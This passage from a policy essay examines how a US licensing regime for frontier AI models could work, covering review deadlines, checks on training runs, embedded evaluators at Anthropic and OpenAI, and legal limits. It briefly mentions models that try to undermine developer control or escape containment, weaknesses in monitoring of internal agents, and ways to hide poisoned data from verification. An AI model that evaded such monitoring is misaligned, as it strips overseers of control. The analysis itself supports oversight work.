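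A regulator could block a model without formally refusing it by repeatedly extending the review. To prevent this, Congress could allow one extension of, say, 30 days, after which the head of the agency would have to approve the model or refuse it with written reasons. The developer could challenge a refusal in court, or seek a court order for a decision if the agency failed to make one.

The review deadline also needs a fair starting point. If a developer submits half its evidence at the start and the rest on day 80, the regulator has only 10 days of a 90-day review left to assess it. The NRC deals with this by checking that an application is complete before the review period begins. PolicyRisk's *NRC Makeover* reports that the 2025 order lets the agency pause its new deadlines only if the applicant fails to do its part. An AI law could copy both rules, as long as the regulator had to say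 quickly whether an application was complete. Otherwise the delay would move to the period before the review begins, as much of it did for the US460.

### Writing the rules can take longer than the reviews

A regulator that reviewed every model in 90 days could still fall behind if it took a year to change its tests. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the steps an American agency normally takes to make an important rule. The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days on the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then spend another 90 days on the final version. These steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. OpenAI would typically release about four models in that time.

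A regulator may need separate approval before asking developers for new information. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 with the budget office's final 60-day review. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of these requirements. The law already has exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs, but a court might not accept that every new AI test was an emergency.

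Khan gives a reason to be careful with exemptions from public comment and written explanations. These procedures make it harder for the companies with the most expertise to shape the rules in private. They also help developers plan, because regulators can't change the requirements overnight.

Congress could keep the slow process for the general standard, such as how much a model may help an inexperienced person make a weapon, and let the regulator change the tests for that standard within weeks. The regulator could publish its reasons with each change and take comments afterwards. This would work less well if a new test effectively changed the standard, for example by counting help that the old test had ignored.

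### Delay as a cost and as the purpose of the gate

People who want faster reviews point out that a safe and useful product does no good while it waits for approval. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports mandatory vetting of frontier models but accepts that they "ship on a timescale of months", while government agencies can take years or even decades to act. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that American regulators approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. With AI, a delay can also harm security. A model that finds flaws in software could help hospitals and banks repair them, and every month of review leaves those flaws open to attackers who have other tools. Sexton would therefore give access first to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

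Guerra and Khlaaf take nearly the opposite view of nuclear licensing. They think the process needs much of the time it takes, because people use that time to understand a plant and find its faults. They also blame AI companies for part of the pressure to go faster. Data centres need electricity within a few years, but nuclear projects often take ten to twenty, so the companies' demands encourage governments to relax their safety rules. This complicates the case for modelling AI regulators on nuclear ones, because nuclear regulators are themselves changing, partly to serve the AI industry.

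In its account of the first year under Trump's order, the NRC (2026) says that rigorous safety regulation and rapid innovation "can, and must, go together". It lists a reactor licence renewal that it finished in under 12 months, its fastest ever, and five completed rules out of a planned 27. These figures show that the agency has become faster, but they are weak evidence about safety, because a mistake in a licence can take many years to cause an accident.

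Whether a delay was worthwhile depends on what people did with the time. The last year of the EPR's assessment produced new safety evidence and design changes, but a model waiting in a queue gets neither. To show how the time was used, a regulator could publish, for each review, how many days the model waited for a team, how many the team spent examining it, how many the developer took to answer questions, and what changed as a result.

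## What can inspectors check when there is no plant?

The regulator needs some way to confirm that the operator is telling the truth. Nuclear and offshore inspectors can confirm a good deal by visiting. Training an AI model also requires large buildings full of machines that inspectors can identify. A common objection to permission gates for AI is that there is nothing to visit because a model is only a file, but that is true only of the finished model.

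### What a visit can establish

A reactor stays in one place for decades, so an inspector can return to the same pump every week. On a walkdown, the inspector follows a pipe from tank to pump to valve, checks that each part is where the drawings show it, and compares the gauges with the control-room log. Inspectors can do the same on an offshore platform. If something is seriously wrong, the regulator can order a shutdown and see whether the operator has obeyed.

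The NRC has posted resident inspectors at American power plants since 1978, usually at least two to a site. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, gives them access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must give them an office, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

Even so, inspectors can work beside a hazard for years and miss it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the coolant. Resident NRC inspectors had been on site while the corrosion spread. The plant's operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about earlier inspections of the lid.

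### Chips, buildings and power

A training run on 75,000 chips at one site needs about 112 megawatts if each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling. That is roughly as much power as 90,000 American homes use. The substation and cooling equipment show up in satellite images, and a regulator could ask the electricity company for meter readings.

Inspectors could also check the chips against a register. Only a few companies design chips suited to frontier training, so a government could make them record the serial number and buyer of each one. Inspectors would compare a random sample of the chips in a building with the register. If 1 percent of the chips were unregistered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors can't sample chips in a building that nobody has declared, so the register has to record where each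 chip goes from the factory onwards.

Power readings give inspectors some idea of whether chips are training a model or serving customers. During pretraining, tens of thousands of chips work in step, and Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 models could make a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Serving customers usually produces a smoother pattern. But operators can even out the jumps with batteries or dummy calculations, and they have a legitimate reason to do so because the jumps strain the grid. Power readings also cannot show which model the chips are training, or on what data.

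### Is the declared run the real one?

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training code, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints. From time to time, the chips record a fingerprint, or hash, of the weights they hold. This is a short number computed from all of those weights, and changing even one weight changes it. An inspector compares the fingerprints with the transcript, then repeats a few pieces of the training to confirm that one checkpoint leads to the next.

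A developer that hands over a fingerprint every day cannot later replace an embarrassing checkpoint with a less embarrassing one. A chip can sign a fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, which shows that the fingerprint came from that chip. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, can already sign a report of its own identity and basic software.

Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so the inspector samples. Suppose that the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints in a 116-day run, one about every 17 minutes, and has lied about 1 percent of the intervals between them. If the inspector repeats *m* intervals chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one lie is about

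1 − 0.99ᵐ,

which reaches 95 percent when *m* is about 300. That is 3 percent of the run, or about $12.5 million at $2 an hour for each chip. With only 1,000 checkpoints, the inspector would have to repeat about 260 much longer intervals, or 26 percent of the run. Frequent checkpoints therefore make inspection far cheaper. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint from which training can restart takes up about 14 terabytes. Storing 10,000 of them would cost about $4 million at $30 a terabyte, or 1 percent of the cost of the chips' time.

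Sampling often misses small falsifications. If the developer falsified a single interval, perhaps to hide some poisoned data, 300 repeats would find it only 3 percent of the time. Even an honest developer's results may not match the repeat exactly, because chips can add long lists of numbers in a different order and round them differently, and the tiny errors grow. The inspector therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that tolerance. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues published an early scheme of this type, called proof-of-learning, and other researchers soon found ways to forge its proofs. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches between different types of chip, but the largest model they used had 117 million weights.

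Reinforcement learning needs another check, since much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks. An inspector can test whether the declared checkpoint would have produced the recorded attempts, which is faster than generating them again. The company Prime Intellect used a check like this in 2025 when it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, partly on computers whose owners it did not trust.

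| Check | What it can confirm | How mature it is | With several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power meters | The size of a site and roughly when it is busy | Usable now | Each site is smaller and easier to overlook |
| Chip records | Who holds how many chips | Ordinary stock-keeping, but tracing chips already sold would be slow | Every site has to be in the register |
| Signed training logs | Which software and weights a chip held at a given time | Chips can sign basic reports; a signed log of a whole frontier run is a research goal | Logs from all the sites have to agree |
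| Saved checkpoints with fingerprints | That nobody rewrote the history afterwards | Developers already save checkpoints, and fingerprints are routine | Little changes if the sites regularly combine their results |
| Partial re-computation | That the declared code and data produce the declared weights | Published tests use models far below frontier size | Sometimes easier, if each site's share can be repeated alone |
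| Mathematical proof of every step | The same, without showing the inspector the data | Far too slow: one 2024 system needed 15 minutes a step for 10 million weights | Little changes |

Developers have spread training over several sites for years. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across multiple data centres in 2023. That year, Google DeepMind also published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for as many as 500 steps before combining results, so the groups can be far apart. If a developer split 75,000 chips among 50 sites, each site would draw only about 2 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. However, an inspector could repeat one site's 500 steps without the other 49 sites. For a site abroad, the inspector would need a foreign government's help.

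A regulator could start now with chip registers, meter readings and fingerprints, which would make a large secret run at a known site risky for the developer. If the regulator refused permission until somebody had repeated 3 percent of a frontier run, it would be relying on a method that researchers have not publicly shown to work at that size.

### What the records leave out

If every check succeeds, the regulator knows that the developer trained the declared model on the declared data, and that the file under test came from that run. It still does not know what the model can do, because nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights the way an engineer reads a drawing.

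Much of the danger also depends on how a company uses and monitors its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. Inspectors would not find either in a training log. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* adds that unless companies have a duty to disclose, the government cannot confidently know what abilities they are creating before public deployment.

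*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a middle course, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. But verifying a claim about monitoring or staff conduct usually requires someone to see inside the company.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The company also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the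 company they evaluate.

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR remove some sensitive information but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

The first major result came from a project that began before the October announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. Their best estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9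 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

An outsider with access only to released models could hardly have made that attribution, and a regulator would need a similar one to enforce a limit on the pace of research. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

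Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was going to examine how the company divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. A company might make claims about this division to a regulator, and an inspector with legal powers could have finished the check.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

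Altman promised "employee-like access" in September too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary and fall short of what he promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. The part of the programme closest to inspecting a training run is METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will have access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits.

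Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but it does not pay them. Transluce may say publicly what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. Those results will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

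In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this work.

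Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but does not think they meet Altman's promise. That assessment seems fair. Even a short visit can turn up problems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

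### Resident inspectors and bank supervisors

| | NRC resident inspectors | Supervisors of the largest US banks | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | Federal law | Federal law | Company's agreement | Company's agreement |
| Access | Like a plant employee's | Almost any record, and staff | "Employee-like", with limits | Selected models, tests and records |
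| Duration | Continuous | Continuous | Ongoing, if Anthropic continues it | Six weeks |
| Publication | Public inspection reports | Mostly confidential | Conclusions, with redactions | Released models only, with redactions |
| Who can order a halt | NRC | Bank regulators | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Bank supervision is the closer comparison, as Amodei suggests. A bank's risks lie in its decisions, records and software, and can change within days without anyone moving equipment. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The teams read daily, weekly and monthly reports, met managers regularly, and examined some subjects in depth. A team of 20 at each of five AI developers would require 100 people, which a government can afford if it can hire them.

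People who work closely with a company may come to see things its way, or hope to work there. Bank regulators rotate their examiners and restrict some from taking jobs at banks they have supervised. A similar problem has already arisen in AI, where a member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

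METR runs on donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. The need for access alone creates pressure, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges. In the pilot it covers, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Bank supervisors make such comparisons by examining the same subject at several banks at once, which they can do because banks cannot refuse to be examined.

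Access also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

The SAFE AI Act could legally require the access that now depends on the company's invitation. Under the discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies. The bill would also impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. If the final law gave the evaluators a right to see company records, they could complete the check that Anthropic dropped.

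### Permission that nobody can withdraw

An inspector's findings are most useful if the regulator can still stop the hazard. Operators can end a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, though they must keep cooling the fuel long afterwards. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and OpenAI can halt its research jobs from one central system.

Several proposals in Congress would make such shutdowns compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

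These powers fail once other people have the weights. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes and takes a little over an hour to copy at one gigabit a second. A court can order the developer and well-known websites to stop offering the file, but it cannot find every copy on private computers. Theft is also harder to notice than in the nuclear industry, where inspectors can detect a shortage by weighing uranium and plutonium and comparing the total with the books, because copying weights leaves the original in place. Revoking permission for a hosted model therefore works only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

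Researchers can study published weights without asking a company for access, which removes much of the difficulty that METR and Transluce face. Refusing permission to publish also achieves less if a competitor publishes a similar model. But permission is in effect permanent, and the regulator has to decide on that basis.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that is discovered only after release and does the same harm every day. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after three days, the public suffers three days of harm. If the weights are published and stay useful to attackers for three years, the public suffers about 1,095 days of harm, or 365 times as much. For publishing the weights to carry the same expected harm as hosting the model, the chance that the regulator had missed such an ability would have to be 365 times smaller. Defenders may adapt and lower the ratio, but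 attackers may also build better tools around the old model.

Before allowing a developer to publish a model's weights, a regulator should test the most dangerous version that someone else could make from them, with the refusals trained away and the best available tools attached. Removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining may help. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained this way resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would not need to retrain them.

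## Could an AI licensing agency refuse permission and make the refusal hold?

Even if inspectors find a serious fault, the agency's refusal may be ineffective. A court might overturn it, or the agency's staff might not understand the model well enough to defend it. A president might overrule the agency, or customers might switch to a similar model from abroad.

### The need for a statute

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides something of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down a plan to push power companies away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier models would raise a major question, and they find no agency with the power to do it. CAISI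 belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can write voluntary standards but cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them. President Biden based the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law mainly to secure supplies for defence, so it is a weak basis for keeping a product off the market.

The major questions doctrine may be losing some of its importance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that an emergency power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

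This does not help anyone who hopes to license AI without Congress. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress grants tariff powers clearly and with careful limits, and Justice Elena Kagan reasoned similarly. Congress was equally explicit when it created licences for drugs, aircraft and reactors, so a court would probably doubt that an older, general law authorises an agency to license AI. A new statute would not have to list every test, but it should say plainly that the agency may refuse a training run, internal use or a release.

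### Is a model speech?

Even a clear statute has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated the program's source code as expression because researchers use such code to explain ideas. Mark and Scher conclude that training code probably has similar protection. They think the weights, which are trillions of numbers, probably do not, because people don't use them to discuss ideas. A model's outputs probably count as the speech of the person using it, and the public also has a right to receive them.

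Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and shape guardrails. On that view, a regulator that withholds permission until a developer changes its guardrails is interfering with protected editorial choices.

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first judge to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties then settled. Another case is before the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that case to clarify some of the limits on AI regulation, although the case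 concerns fake nude images, not catastrophic risk.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong speech protection. Requiring a licence to release a model would then be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, and courts would expect four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. That burden conflicts with nuclear and offshore practice, where the operator has to justify approval.

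The conflict may be avoidable. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for adult businesses, the leading opinion required a prompt decision and prompt access to a court. It did not make the city start the lawsuit, because officials were not judging the content of anyone's speech and an applicant whose business depended on the licence had good reason to sue. In 2002 the Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme for events in Chicago's parks did not need the full set of safeguards. The burden that an AI law can place on developers may therefore depend on whether the regulator tests conduct, such as whether a model breaks out of its sealed environment, or the content of text, such as whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen.

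If a court treats a rule as content-based, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Governments usually lose under that standard, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a rule against helping people make biological weapons could survive on similar grounds. They were less sure about a rule aimed at models escaping human control, because in September 2025 they knew of no demonstration of AI causing destruction. Government lawyers can now cite the break-ins of 2026, though the damage was small.

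Courts apply an easier test to content-neutral rules. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that the sellers of a trading program register with the government, partly because customers were supposed to follow the program's signals mechanically. Nobody needs to read the commands an AI agent sends to a computer, so conditions on weight security, containment and internet access should be among the easiest to defend. Refusing to let a developer publish weights because of the text they can produce may be the refusal that matters most, but it would be much harder to defend.

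### When the developer gets a hearing

The Constitution also entitles people to fair procedure before the government takes their property, and a licence can count as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the university did not have to give him a hearing, because his contract entitled him to nothing after the year ended. Mark and Scher infer from the case that if AI licences expire unless the agency renews them, a developer cannot claim an indefinite right to keep its model in use, and that the statute should state at which stage any right begins.

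A regulator must normally hold a hearing before revoking a licence that is still in force. In 1908 the US Supreme Court recognised an exception for emergencies, after officials in Chicago seized spoiled food from a cold store. An AI regulator could probably use this exception to suspend a dangerous hosted model, provided the developer could contest the order soon afterwards.

It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for a model it refused, since the developer might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The government would have a stronger case if it had permitted the training on the condition that the developer proceed at its own risk.

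### Does the agency have the staff?

A refusal is easier to overturn if the people who made it cannot explain the evidence. CAISI is far smaller than the nuclear regulators. The British figures in the table are approximate and date from the mid-2020s.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $892.3 million requested for 2027 | 2,606 full-time equivalents | Fees from licensees |
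| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | A little over £100 million | About 700 | Charges to industry |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | Taxpayers |
| CAISI | $11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Money for about 30 technical staff in 2026 | Taxpayers |

The NRC figures are down from 2026, by 8.1 percent in money and 7 percent in staff. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figures for CAISI. Other estimates for 2026 differ slightly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) mentions $10 million, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gets about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. CAISI's staff figure is $11 million divided by the think tank's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, which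 leaves nothing for computing.

The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year for the jobs it already has, such as building tests and watching foreign models, and licensing would add to that. Suppose a licensing agency employed ten review teams of 15 people and stationed 20 supervisors at each of five developers. At $350,000 each, those 250 people would cost $87.5 million a year. Adding the institute's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing brings the total to about $114 million, roughly an eighth of the NRC's request. If the five developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $23 million a year.

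The cost is manageable, and hiring is probably the harder problem. The think tank's model assumes a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, but leading AI companies pay their senior researchers several times that. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would make hiring harder still, because it would create a new under secretary to run the regime without authorising a budget for the office or giving it special power to pay experts more. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed higher salaries.

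The agency can develop some of its expertise after it starts regulating. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for a technology they barely know. They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier models safe and secure, supervise closely, and add specific rules as the regulator learns. But a court reviewing a licence for protected speech will look for clearer standards than "safe and secure". The agency may therefore have to write precise rules for release sooner than is ideal, and keep the broad principles for matters such as security, where it has more legal freedom.

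### Verifiers whom developers pay

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations might ease the shortage of experts. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that they could recruit former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and safety researchers more easily than the government can. Every six months, a verifier would assess whether a very large developer's safety practices were adequate and send the result to the company and the government at the same time. The government could take away the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work. The regime could also adapt as the technology changed, because it would rely on the experts' judgement instead of detailed technical rules in the statute.

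The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, though. King expects competition to reward quality, since no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid one known for being strict.

Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from each client and would lose any client it criticised harshly. With five clients, it gains from going easy on one of them unless that creates at least a 20 percent chance of losing its licence, and with it all $50 million. With a single client, the threat of losing its licence hardly deters it, because an honest but harsh report would lose it the same $10 million. This is a concern at the frontier, where only a handful of companies would need a full assessment.

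An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and that the factories polluted less. An AI law could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because a second team can check the smoke from a chimney more easily than a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

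Even with better incentives, the FRONTIER Act would not create a licensing system. It would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but as Sexton points out, it would not require anyone to decide before release whether the public should get the model.

### Protecting incumbents and punishing enemies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that an established company asks for regulation because it can bear its burden more easily than newer rivals can.

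A licensing requirement could favor established companies. If a safety case costs $20 million, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion a year. A newcomer might spend about $140 million on chip time for a first frontier run of 10²⁶ operations, so the same safety case would add 14 percent to that cost. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve companies' relative positions from when it began. But Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic's own training and research, and a rule covering only runs that cost over $100 million would not apply to most start-ups.

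Regulatory capture can happen unintentionally. Mark and Scher suggest modelling the government's tests on industry documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to help persuade a court that the rules target real risks. But OpenAI would then have largely written the standard its competitors had to meet. An agency that wanted the legal benefit could draw on several companies' frameworks and outside critics, and publish its reasons for each choice.

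Political misuse is currently the more serious worry in the United States. Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) quotes Judge Rita Lin's March ruling, which found strong evidence that the government had broken the law in its dispute with Anthropic. In June, Commerce restricted Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government could rule out favouritism, though the different treatment does not prove it.

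Congress used to protect regulators' independence by creating commissions whose members the president could not dismiss over a disagreement. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed that protection from members of the Federal Trade Commission. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) says the decision also covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the Court ruled on only one agency, but that similar protections elsewhere now look precarious. Under either interpretation, Congress can no longer count on an AI commission being able to refuse a model that the president wants released.

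The remaining safeguards are procedural. If the agency publishes its criteria, a refused company can compare itself with a rival that passed. If it gives written reasons, a judge can check them against the evidence, reading any classified test results in private. The Constitution also offers some help to a company that officials single out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of land from a resident before connecting her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her claim of unequal treatment go ahead.

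These protections are much better at correcting unfair refusals than unfair approvals. A company that gets an undeserved licence will not appeal, and members of the public may struggle to show a court that the approval has harmed them personally. The agency should therefore have to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and record every contact with the White House about a pending case. Congress could also require an inspector general to review a sample of approvals.

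### If a similar model is available elsewhere

The leading open-weight models lag the best closed models by about four months, and many of them are Chinese. These Chinese models are also popular in the United States. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies that had adopted them. If Washington refused to license an American model and a Chinese developer published an equally capable one four months later, the refusal might seem to have done little except shift customers to a foreign supplier.

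How much the refusal achieved depends on the danger. If the fear is that criminals will misuse the model, they can use whichever model is available, so the refusal protects people mainly until the next one appears. A four-month delay may still be valuable if software companies use it to repair the flaws that the refused model found. If the fear is that a developer will lose control of its own model, each refusal removes one source of risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping one of them lowers the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe from 4.9 percent to 3.9 percent.

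The four-month lag might also grow if American developers released less, because followers that rely on distillation cannot learn from a model that only its developer can use.

Applying the licence to every model sold or hosted in the United States, wherever the developer trained it, could limit displacement. Drug law already works this way. A foreign developer would need permission to serve American customers, and American cloud companies could not lawfully host an unlicensed model. The rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, but it would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy. It might also face a First Amendment challenge, because in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad.

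Chip controls work earlier, by making it harder for foreign developers to train a competing model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into the country in 2024. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so the controls can delay a competitor but probably cannot stop one permanently. It would still make little sense to refuse a model at home while selling foreign developers the chips to build an equivalent.

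An international agreement would deal with the problem most directly, but is the hardest to get. Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreed to stop importing those chemicals from countries that had not joined, so staying outside meant losing customers. An AI treaty could similarly close its members' markets to unlicensed models. But ozone-safe substitutes soon made the chemicals easier to give up, whereas a government that gave up a powerful AI model might fear falling behind militarily. It would want strong proof that its rivals had stopped too, and the methods for checking training runs cannot yet provide it.

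### Liability, disclosure and audits

People who distrust licensing often prefer to let developers release what they like and pay for any harm. Courts are already hearing such claims. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one from a pastor who blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026), Lyons argues that free speech protections still let courts punish some chatbot outputs, such as those whose content the First Amendment does not protect.

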